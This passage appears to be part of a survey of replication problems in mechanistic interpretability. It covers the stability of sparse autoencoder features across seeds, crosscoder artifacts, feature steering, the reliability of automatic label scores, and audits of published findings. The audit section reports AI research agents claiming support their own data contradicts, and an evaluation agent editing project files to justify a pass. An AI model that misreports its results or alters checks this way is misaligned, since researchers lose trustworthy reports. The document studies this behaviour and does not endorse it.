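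They also tested whether detection depends on a single "yes" direction. If it did, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. But when they took differences between pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions triggered detection for 23.3% of the pairs. This counts against a simple bias toward "yes", though Sridharan's loss-of-confidence explanation would also predict that opposite disturbances can have the same effect. Testing whether the same gates also suppress "yes" on unrelated questions would help distinguish these explanations.

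The circuit appears to come from assistant training. Base Gemma reported an injected concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not one was present. In OLMo, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. These results make it less surprising that models of similar size give different results, and support Lindsey's finding that base models fail the test.

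A circuit that detects disturbances may not be introspective in Lindsey's sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be highly accurate without representing anything about the model's own states. They also point out that in Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on every injection trial, so accuracy can't show whether the model is reporting the injection or the unusual state.

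Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or anomalies in general by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model toward a concept without any injection. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish between the two. This suggests general anomaly detection rather than awareness of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a prompt also changes a model's internal states, so a model could have access to those states but be confused about what caused them.

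That reply is reasonable, but accepting it means dropping the stronger claim that the models recognise an injection. Whether Claude models do is a more open question. In another of Lindsey's experiments, they could name a word injected while they read a sentence and, when asked separately, repeat the sentence exactly. They can therefore keep injected concepts and text apart to some extent, but Lindsey did not ask them which had come from an injection. Running the gaslight condition on Claude would directly test whether they can tell.

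## Sparse autoencoder features across seeds, models and pipelines

The gates that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B are features of a transcoder, and the rhyme experiments gave very different steering effects when the transcoder changed. Researchers can test how much a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature depends on the SAE that found it. They can train a second SAE on the same activations with a new seed, which changes the random starting weights, and look for the same features. A feature that doesn't reappear may reflect one training run rather than the model.

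### Matching features between two dictionaries

An SAE's features have no natural order, so feature 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 500 in another. Researchers therefore compare directions. Each feature has a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder vector, which sets how strongly it responds to an activation. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

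cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most of the studies below count 0.7 or more as a match, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never come that close, so a match is good evidence that two features are related. They may not be identical, though, because at a cosine of 0.7 about half of a feature's squared length (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) lies outside its partner's direction.

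The simplest method matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but several features can end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment prevents this. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both A features are nearest to B1, but pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives the highest total similarity, 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, even for thousands of features. In practice, the two methods rarely disagree about which features have a match.

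### Features that come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. The share was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

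Many of the missing features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity well. But the closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with it.

The share of features that overlap depends heavily on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features for each token. Standard SAEs, which penalise total activity, overlapped considerably more, and earlier researchers had reported over 90% overlap for small ones trained on GPT-2. Overlap also fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether features replicate, just because they trained different kinds of SAE.

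Public SAEs can hide how much features depend on the seed if they were all trained from the same one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope, its open collection, from the same seed. Another group had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, and some of that agreement may come from the shared starting weights.

To measure stability feature by feature, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also ran the experiment with other types of SAE:

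| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK (main experiment) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The standard SAE is the most stable but explains the least variance. JumpReLU matches the best TopK result with a third as many unstable features, so the trade-off between stability and variance explained isn't strict. Training the main type of SAE on up to 10 billion tokens left about 8% of its features unstable. These figures can't be compared with the 42% and 30%, because Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder vectors and studied a different model.

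They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. This is good evidence that stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned, since SAEs that produced stable features regardless of the activations would have produced them there too.

### Ablating a feature and its match

Two features can have the same decoder direction and still respond to different inputs, because the decoder vector doesn't determine when a feature is active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrated this in a toy network whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, 22 features matched a true feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but two never activated when the true feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of 22 failed in this way.

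Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what matched features do in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a feature, recorded the change δ in the model's output, then separately ablated the feature's partner from another seed and recorded the change δ′. The error is

ε = Σ|δ′ − δ|² / Σ|δ|²

where the sums run over 500 images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Li fixed this bound before measuring the three settings below, each with 2,560 pairs.

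| Model and layer | Features in SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, so the usual threshold works reasonably well as a first screen. It isn't sufficient, though, because about 40% of the pairs above it at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed. The SAEs at that layer were much less sparse, with 552 active features per image patch versus 76 at layer 11, which may explain some of the difference between the two DINOv2 settings.

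The passes are unlikely to be accidental, since none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners. The exact bound matters less than the setting. At layer 11 of DINOv2, a bound of 0.1 lowered the share that passed from 70% to 61%, and a bound of 0.5 raised it to 75%. When a feature had to pass with its partner in each of the four other SAEs, 8%, 33% and 58% of features did so in the three settings. It's unclear whether language models would give similar shares.

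### Different descriptions of the same space

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, a missing feature is no great loss if the second SAE describes the same activity in other terms. A small invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose two SAEs describe activity in a three-dimensional space with these directions:

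| SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |

No cosine between the two sets exceeds 2/3, so not one feature has a match at 0.7. Yet weighted sums of either set can reach every point in the space. (Real SAEs allow only positive weights, so they would need more directions to do this.)

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features from one seed occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of that region also described the unstable features from other seeds well. They then built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared region is therefore enough to produce unstable features, although they don't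 claim that it explains all of them. In GPT-2, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, so finding the region again is little evidence about any particular feature within it.

The unstable features also matter less individually. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To compensate for this difference, the team removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable features still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features.

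Li's experiments are some evidence against this defence. If a second SAE contains the same information in another form, some combination of its features should reproduce the effect of a missing feature. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each original feature and ablated that sum instead. Between 544 and 2,048 pairs per setting fell below the 0.7 threshold, and the fitted replacement passed for at most 11 of them. Gerasimov and colleagues' result concerns only directions, but a working replacement must also be active on the right inputs and by the right amount. Two SAEs can evidently cover much the same space without either having a simple substitute for a feature in the other.

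Good performance overall doesn't settle the matter either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, even 5 million tokens gave nearly as good a reconstruction. They then looked for the same features in a BatchTopK SAE, which sets the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens instead of for each one:

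| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder lead to the same partner | Same partner, and both cosines at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The middle column uses a weak standard. One pair that met it matched a feature for medical terms with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. Even the last column may overstate how well features would replicate with a new seed. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights.

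The defence is sound if the goal is a compact description of a model's activations or ideas about what to test next. It doesn't support claims that the model contains a particular feature or a certain number of features. Researchers who want to make such claims can select features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them to initialise a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one, although some of the features became less stable during that training.

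### Features that only the chat model seemed to have

Sometimes the training method creates a finding that looks like a fact about the model. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each feature j has one strength fⱼ but two decoder vectors, one for each model:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated this analysis on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found 3,176 "chat-only" features, meaning features whose base vector had shrunk almost to zero. Most of these represented something that the base model also contained, so a near-zero base vector is not enough to show that chat training introduced a feature.

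The cause was the penalty that keeps features sparse, which is fⱼ multiplied by the combined length of the two vectors. It can shrink a small but useful base vector to zero, so that the information ends up in the reconstruction error. The penalty is also the same whether a shared concept is represented once or split in two. A shared feature with a strength of 1 and two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Splitting it into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature gives (1 + 0) + (0 + 1), which is also 2. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind that pointed in exactly the same direction. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes results consistent with such splitting. Comparisons of two models gave nearly equal numbers of exclusive features for each, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts.

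To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues calculated the scale at which each chat-only feature best fitted the base model's activations, and divided it by the scale that best fitted the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. They did this separately for the reconstruction and the error, because one of the two problems shows up in the reconstruction and the other in the error.

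The team also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no such penalty and instead limits the number of active features, so representing one concept twice uses up two places. Most of its chat-only features passed the same test. To check whether the features mattered for behavior, the team added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over nine early tokens, while the other half closed 6%. In the penalised crosscoder, vector length did not identify the useful half.

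Using all their features, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap. The penalised crosscoder captured the difference between the models as well as the other did, but it still misidentified which features were new.

### Where and how to ablate

Even with a single SAE, the type of ablation can change whether a feature is attributed to a particular attention head, as well as the size of the measured effect. An independent researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase is repeated. Zero-ablating one attention head cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that this head drives it. Mean-ablating the same head raised the activity by 7%, and no other head in the layer stood out either. The 57% drop may show only that the feature is sensitive to the abnormal state that zero ablation creates.

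The effect measured for a feature also depends on the token used. Researchers usually choose the token where the feature is most active, but that token varies between SAEs. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, so that each feature could be followed from one to the next. Any two SAEs agreed on a feature's most active token only 13.9% of the time. Differences between SAEs for the same feature accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects. When Noël used the same tokens for all six, that share became indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma 3 1B, using the same tokens reduced it from 11.9% to 2.4%. If a second team finds a different effect, the reason may be that they measured it at a different token.

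### Coffee and coffins

In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had used SAEs to find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that strengthening them changed what the model wrote. Since outsiders can't run Sonnet, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried the same steps on Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used Llama Scope, a public collection with an SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, and automatic labels from o4-mini.

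The basic results carried over. A feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and it responded more strongly to more relevant text. With a steering coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, and a coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. More abstract features, for sadness and for phrases like "would have", also behaved as expected from their labels.

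Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it often had little effect. The right strength varied by feature. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model name coffee at a coefficient of 5 but tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. A tennis feature changed the model's answer for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer at 1, and to tennis only at 2. Each example shows one sampled text per setting, so the switch to soccer could be chance.

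Some features depended on context in ways their labels didn't reveal. One labelled as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded after phrases such as "cup of", even when the next word was "poison", but did not respond to the word "coffee" alone. Another, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead. This feature's activity and effect were consistent with each other, and only its label was wrong.

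Ronge and colleagues argue that a few easily found failures are enough to rule out relying on the method where safety is at stake. That is fair, but they chose their examples by hand and don't estimate how often a typical feature would fail. Their coefficients are also hard to compare with Anthropic's, which were multiples of a feature's maximum activity. In their main text, the coefficient multiplies the feature's current activity, so it should do nothing when the feature is inactive, but in the appendix it multiplies the feature's direction.

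The same steering coefficient can have different effects in different SAEs. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports decoder vectors with lengths from 0.87 to 2.14 in a larger Llama Scope SAE, whereas Gemma Scope fixes every length at 1. Multiplying those Llama vectors by the same coefficient would steer some features almost two and a half times as strongly as others. Repeating a steering experiment therefore requires the vector's length as well as the coefficient.

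### Scores for automatic labels

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so one language model writes a label for each feature and another scores it by using it to predict the feature's activity. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how reliable such scores are, with about 250 features in Pythia 160M and a similar number in Apertus 8B. They kept the features fixed and changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time. Their measure of reliability is

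ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps the same score when the procedure changes. A value near 0, or slightly below it, means that the scores barely distinguish one feature from another. The table covers three of the four kinds of score tested, with Pythia first and Apertus second. Simulation predicts a feature's activity token by token, detection picks out the texts that activate it, and fuzzing checks whether marked words fit the label.

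| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Some of the variation between text collections may be genuine, since a feature for program code will score differently on Wikipedia. That can't explain why a new random draw from the same collection has such a large effect. A low ICC could partly mean that the features were all about equally interpretable, but ranking them would be no more useful in that case. For simulation and detection, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance.

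Averages were much steadier. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, so a second team could reproduce a paper's average and still disagree about which features are clearest. Researchers often use these scores to compare types of SAE, but SAE type accounted for less than 7% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the random draw accounted for 59%.

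A high detection score is also weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs for the GPT-2 with random weights could get high detection scores, even though most of their features did not reappear with a new seed.

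## Audits that cover many interpretability results at once

Each replication described so far tested one finding, picked because it was well known, surprising or easy to retest. An audit applies the same checks to many studies, so it could in principle estimate how often interpretability results hold up. The audits published in 2026 do not provide that estimate, because of how their samples were chosen and what was counted as a failure. They are more useful for showing which kinds of claim tend to lack support.

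### Thirty projects and a checklist

*The Story is Not the Science* covers 30 research projects in three groups of ten. In the first group, an AI agent repeated known results, including the name circuit, the year circuit and modular addition. In the second, the agent studied open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm or processes typos. The third group was code that human researchers had released with their papers, including the code for ROME.

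A separate evaluation agent then read each project's documents, ran its code and filled in a checklist of yes-or-no items under three headings:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the recorded results, for example, and whether the main results come with error bars or statistical tests.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs correctly, and whether a fresh session without access to the report gets the same results (to within 5%).
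- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for at least one example in a new model and one in new data.

Three of the paper's authors served as human experts and applied the same checklist, with one expert per project.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item. All 20 agent projects and four of the ten human ones, 80% of the total, failed the item on statistical uncertainty. Among other coherence failures, seven projects did not justify important choices or conclusions, and two relied on effects too small to support their conclusions.

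An agent's conclusion can contradict its own evidence. In one agent's attempt to replicate the name circuit, the logit difference with only the agent's circuit working was −4.2% of the full model's, so the circuit leaned slightly towards the wrong name. The published circuit had kept 87%. The agent still wrote that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, and the team suspects that it remembered the published conclusion from its training data. Anyone who compared only the conclusions would have recorded a successful replication. In a project on unanswerable questions, the agent claimed that its circuit was important, but ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the impact of ablating random components.

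The evaluation agent found 67 of the 87 failures the human experts found, and 51 they had missed. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when the team withheld the code or prevented the agent from running it. A reviewer, human or AI, who reads only the paper would probably miss many of the same problems.

### What a failure rate of 90% includes

Agents wrote two thirds of the projects, so the totals mostly reflect agents' work. The human repositories did only a little better, passing 78.9% of items compared with about 75% for the agents, but many of the failures have little bearing on whether a finding is true. A block of code that crashed counted as a failure even if the agent fixed the problem in the next block. Code that repeated an earlier computation also counted as a failure, though the evaluation agent and the experts agreed on that item only 30–40% of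 the time. One human repository contained a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket. Another had a more serious problem: it lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, so outsiders cannot check those results.

The scoring rules also raise the rate. The agent evaluated every project three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time. If each run independently had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound item, that item would fail 27% of the time. In practice the three runs usually agreed, and a majority vote left the failure rate for statistical uncertainty at 80%. Counting projects with at least one failure probably has a larger effect. There were at least ten reproducibility items, and a project with an independent 10% chance of failing each of ten items would fail at least one 65% of the time.

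For these reasons, 90% is not the failure rate of published interpretability findings. The generalizability results, by contrast, are too favorable, because one successful example was enough to pass. The evaluation agent sometimes checked only whether early layers did something similar in the new model, a test the human experts considered too weak. It also tended to avoid negative verdicts, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

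### Published explanations as an answer key

Developers of research agents often test them on published work. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce 16 papers, and human experts and a language model graded the attempts. Such grades measure how reliably an agent carries out experiments, not whether the papers were right.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* gives reasons to doubt even a close match with a published explanation. The team gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could inspect attention patterns and logits, patch activations and write its own prompts. GPT-5 then matched each of its explanations to one from the original paper. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in a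 single pass. The grading therefore did not reward designing further experiments, which is most of what a researcher would want such an agent to do.

Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When the team checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in 42% of cases. That is common enough to explain the label, but the head usually attends most to another token. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

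The other problem is that Claude may remember the published findings. When asked about the name circuit without seeing any experimental results, Claude listed the circuit's heads and their functions. During the experiments, it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so its reports gave little sign that it already knew the circuit. In another task, a model tracks which object is in which box. Claude did not claim to recognise this task, but it could still guess a plausible algorithm for it.

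To see how much Claude relied on the evidence, the team mixed real results from the name task with randomly rearranged ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × rearranged result

Accuracy hardly changed until α exceeded 0.7, then fell sharply, which shows that Claude was using the experimental results and not only its memory. The stable accuracy below 0.7 is harder to interpret because Claude could have filled the gaps from memory or still found the pattern in the noisy data.

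### Testing whether heads are interchangeable

The team's alternative does without an answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. A head's weights divide into a part that determines where it attends (QK) and a part that determines what it writes to the residual stream (OV). The team swapped each part separately and defined the distance between two heads as

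d = ½ (D_QK + D_OV)

where each D measures how much the swap changed the model's next-token probabilities, using 40 prompts per task. They then used a silhouette score to check whether heads in the same group were closer to one another than to heads in other groups. For one head, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

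| Task and model | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Names, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Colored objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Objects in boxes, Llama 7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, which is independent evidence that they reflect something in the models. But 0.21 is not a high score, and the groups for colored objects are barely separated. In GPT-2 small, higher-scoring groupings of the name heads also tended to match the published groups more closely (a rank correlation of 0.74). In Pythia there was almost no relationship (0.03).

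The measure identifies which heads belong together but not what they do, so a correct group would get the same score even if its explanation were wrong. It may also misjudge some pairs. Swapping two unimportant heads will change little even if their functions differ, and two heads with the same function in different layers may not be interchangeable because their inputs differ. The team presents the method as a proof of concept, and for now it seems better suited to checking a published grouping than a mechanism claim.

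### Assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu audited what papers say about their own evidence. To conclude from patching that a circuit causes a behavior, a researcher has to assume, among other things, that the circuit includes every important route to the answer and that the patch does not open a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues had shown that a patch can open a dormant route. None of the ten papers in the main audit had a section stating such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, although three included a partial check. The two papers that clearly distinguished a good score from a justified causal claim were both critiques of interpretability methods.

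A single coder made these judgements, and some are open to dispute. For example, the audit lists no such check for the original name-circuit paper, although that paper's deliberate search for bad cases tested whether the circuit was complete.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Depending on how disagreements are resolved, between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of the assumptions. The coders' agreement was modest, at 0.43 for this question and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu consider their most secure result to be that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found such a section in the main text. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence on this point.

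Joshi and colleagues describe the same gap in work on SAEs, where a label can predict when a feature is active without showing that the feature causes anything. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. They acknowledge that this could become boilerplate. The list would still help a second team, which could test the weakest assumption first instead of repeating an experiment that takes it for granted.

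### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Researchers often assign a function to an attention head because ablating it harms a task, a probe can read relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied a harder test to such claims. If a head causes the model to add, moving its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add there too.

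The study covered versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and five kinds of short problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem, and found no head that clearly transferred its operation.

Ablating five heads in Qwen divided the probability of the right answer on clock-time problems by about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 for other kinds of problem. Restoring the most important head, 0.0, at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt made the addition prompt's answer 3.4 times as likely, but when both prompts asked for the same operation, the source prompt's answer still became 3.8 times as likely. The head evidently carried something broader about the source prompt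 than the instruction to add.

Other heads that passed the first three tests failed the fourth in different ways:

| Model | Problem | Head | Damage repaired by restoring the head at prompt tokens | Change in log-probability of the source prompt's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | Comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | Comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
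| Mistral 7B | Dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | Comparison | 8.1 | 95% | No clear gain over controls |

The models may still have a movable representation of the operation despite these failures, because the subtraction prompt contains its own instruction, which other heads can read. Quirke's positive controls fit this explanation. Adding a known task direction to Qwen raised its success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it could not override an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a small network trained for the purpose, overriding worked in one of three seeds, and the other two did not form a strong enough signal to test.

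The study therefore gives the most reason to doubt claims that a particular head selects an operation. Repeating the ablation, the probe and the repair would not test those claims.

### Which results get repeated, and which repeats appear in print

In 2026, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, gave such work a more formal venue through two programmes. Its Reproducibility Challenge explicitly encouraged negative results and had four themes: stronger baselines, tests of which parts of a method matter, new models or tasks, and other ways of evaluating the results. The second programme was a special track for six-page papers that replicate established findings. The workshop's *Call for Papers* asks for random baselines and effect sizes, and describes this kind of work as "typically challenging to publish".

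The ML Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, became an official track at NeurIPS. Papers must first pass review at TMLR, the journal that certified Wiegman and colleagues' reproduction. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes careful but unsuccessful reproductions as equal in value to confirmations. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to claims published in top conferences and journals since 2025. The date limit excludes causal tracing, the two GPT-2 circuits, and the 2024 study that three teams reproduced. Anthropic's study of rhyme planning also seems to fall outside the track, since the company published it on its own site.

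Convenience also influences which results get audited. The name circuit appears in the 30-project audit, the six-circuit test of agents and Lin and Liu's ten papers, and the first two also share the year circuit and the acronym circuit. These results concern small open models and have well-known answers, so repeated tests of them are a poor guide to less famous findings. Teaching may also influence the choice of target. NeurIPS says a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around the challenge, and all three reproductions of the 2024 study have a co-author at that university.

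The second filter is publication, which could distort the record in either direction. Suppose teams attempt 100 repeats, and 70 succeed and 30 fail. If they publish 10% of the successes and half of the failures, the literature will contain 7 successes and 15 failures, an apparent failure rate of 68%. If they publish half of the successes and 10% of the failures, the apparent rate will be 8%. Venues that reward new insights probably also favor mixed outcomes, in which the main claim holds but an extension finds a limit. Several published repeats of interpretability work have this form, and it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the findings rather than reviewers' preferences.

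Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that many replications and negative results appear only in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never find them. They propose a shared platform where anyone could post such results, link them to the original claims and revise them later. They also mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety work in one place. Either project would make unpublished failures easier to find. To estimate how often findings replicate, someone would also need to choose which findings to test at random, because volunteers would otherwise keep returning to the same few circuits.

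## How to set the tolerance for each kind of claim

Even for a random sample of findings, we can't calculate a replication rate until we decide how close a repeat has to come to the original result. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse published studies and compared its effect sizes with the originals. Of the 169 studies with a usable estimate, 24% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect, and widening the tolerance to 0.20 raised that share to 50%. The model reached the original's qualitative conclusion in 80% of the studies.

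The wider band is too loose for small effects. If a study reports an effect of 0.20, the band runs from 0 to 0.40, so a reanalysis that found no effect would count as agreement. The narrower band may be too strict for any independent analyst. Human researchers had also reanalyzed 82 of the studies, and their results came within 0.05 of the original in 28% of cases and within 0.20 in 66%. The original data were available for most of these studies, so many of the gaps must come from differences in analysis rather than new samples.

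### Rules in use

The checklist in *The Story is Not the Science* passes a repeated result if it falls within 5% of the original. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, used a looser rule for models trained from two different seeds. The two effects must have the same sign, and the larger can be at most 1.5 times the smaller. Kim's models divide their work between two streams, one that stores context (the "state") and one that predicts the next token. Kim disabled parts of each stream and measured how much the model's loss rose:

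| What Kim disabled | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Ratio | Within 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads, separate weights for each stream | 0.150 | 0.124 | 1.2 | Yes |
| The same, in a larger model | 0.081 | 0.081 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Three previous-token heads, shared weights | 0.076 | 0.165 | 2.2 | No |
| Top state layer, separate weights | 2.26 | 0.56 | 4.0 | No |
| The same, in the larger model | 0.47 | 0.11 | 4.3 | No |

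All five effects have the same sign in both seeds, so Kim keeps the failed ones as evidence of direction only, which is sensible. Kim can still claim that disabling the top state layer does damage, but the 2.26 figure applies only to one training run.

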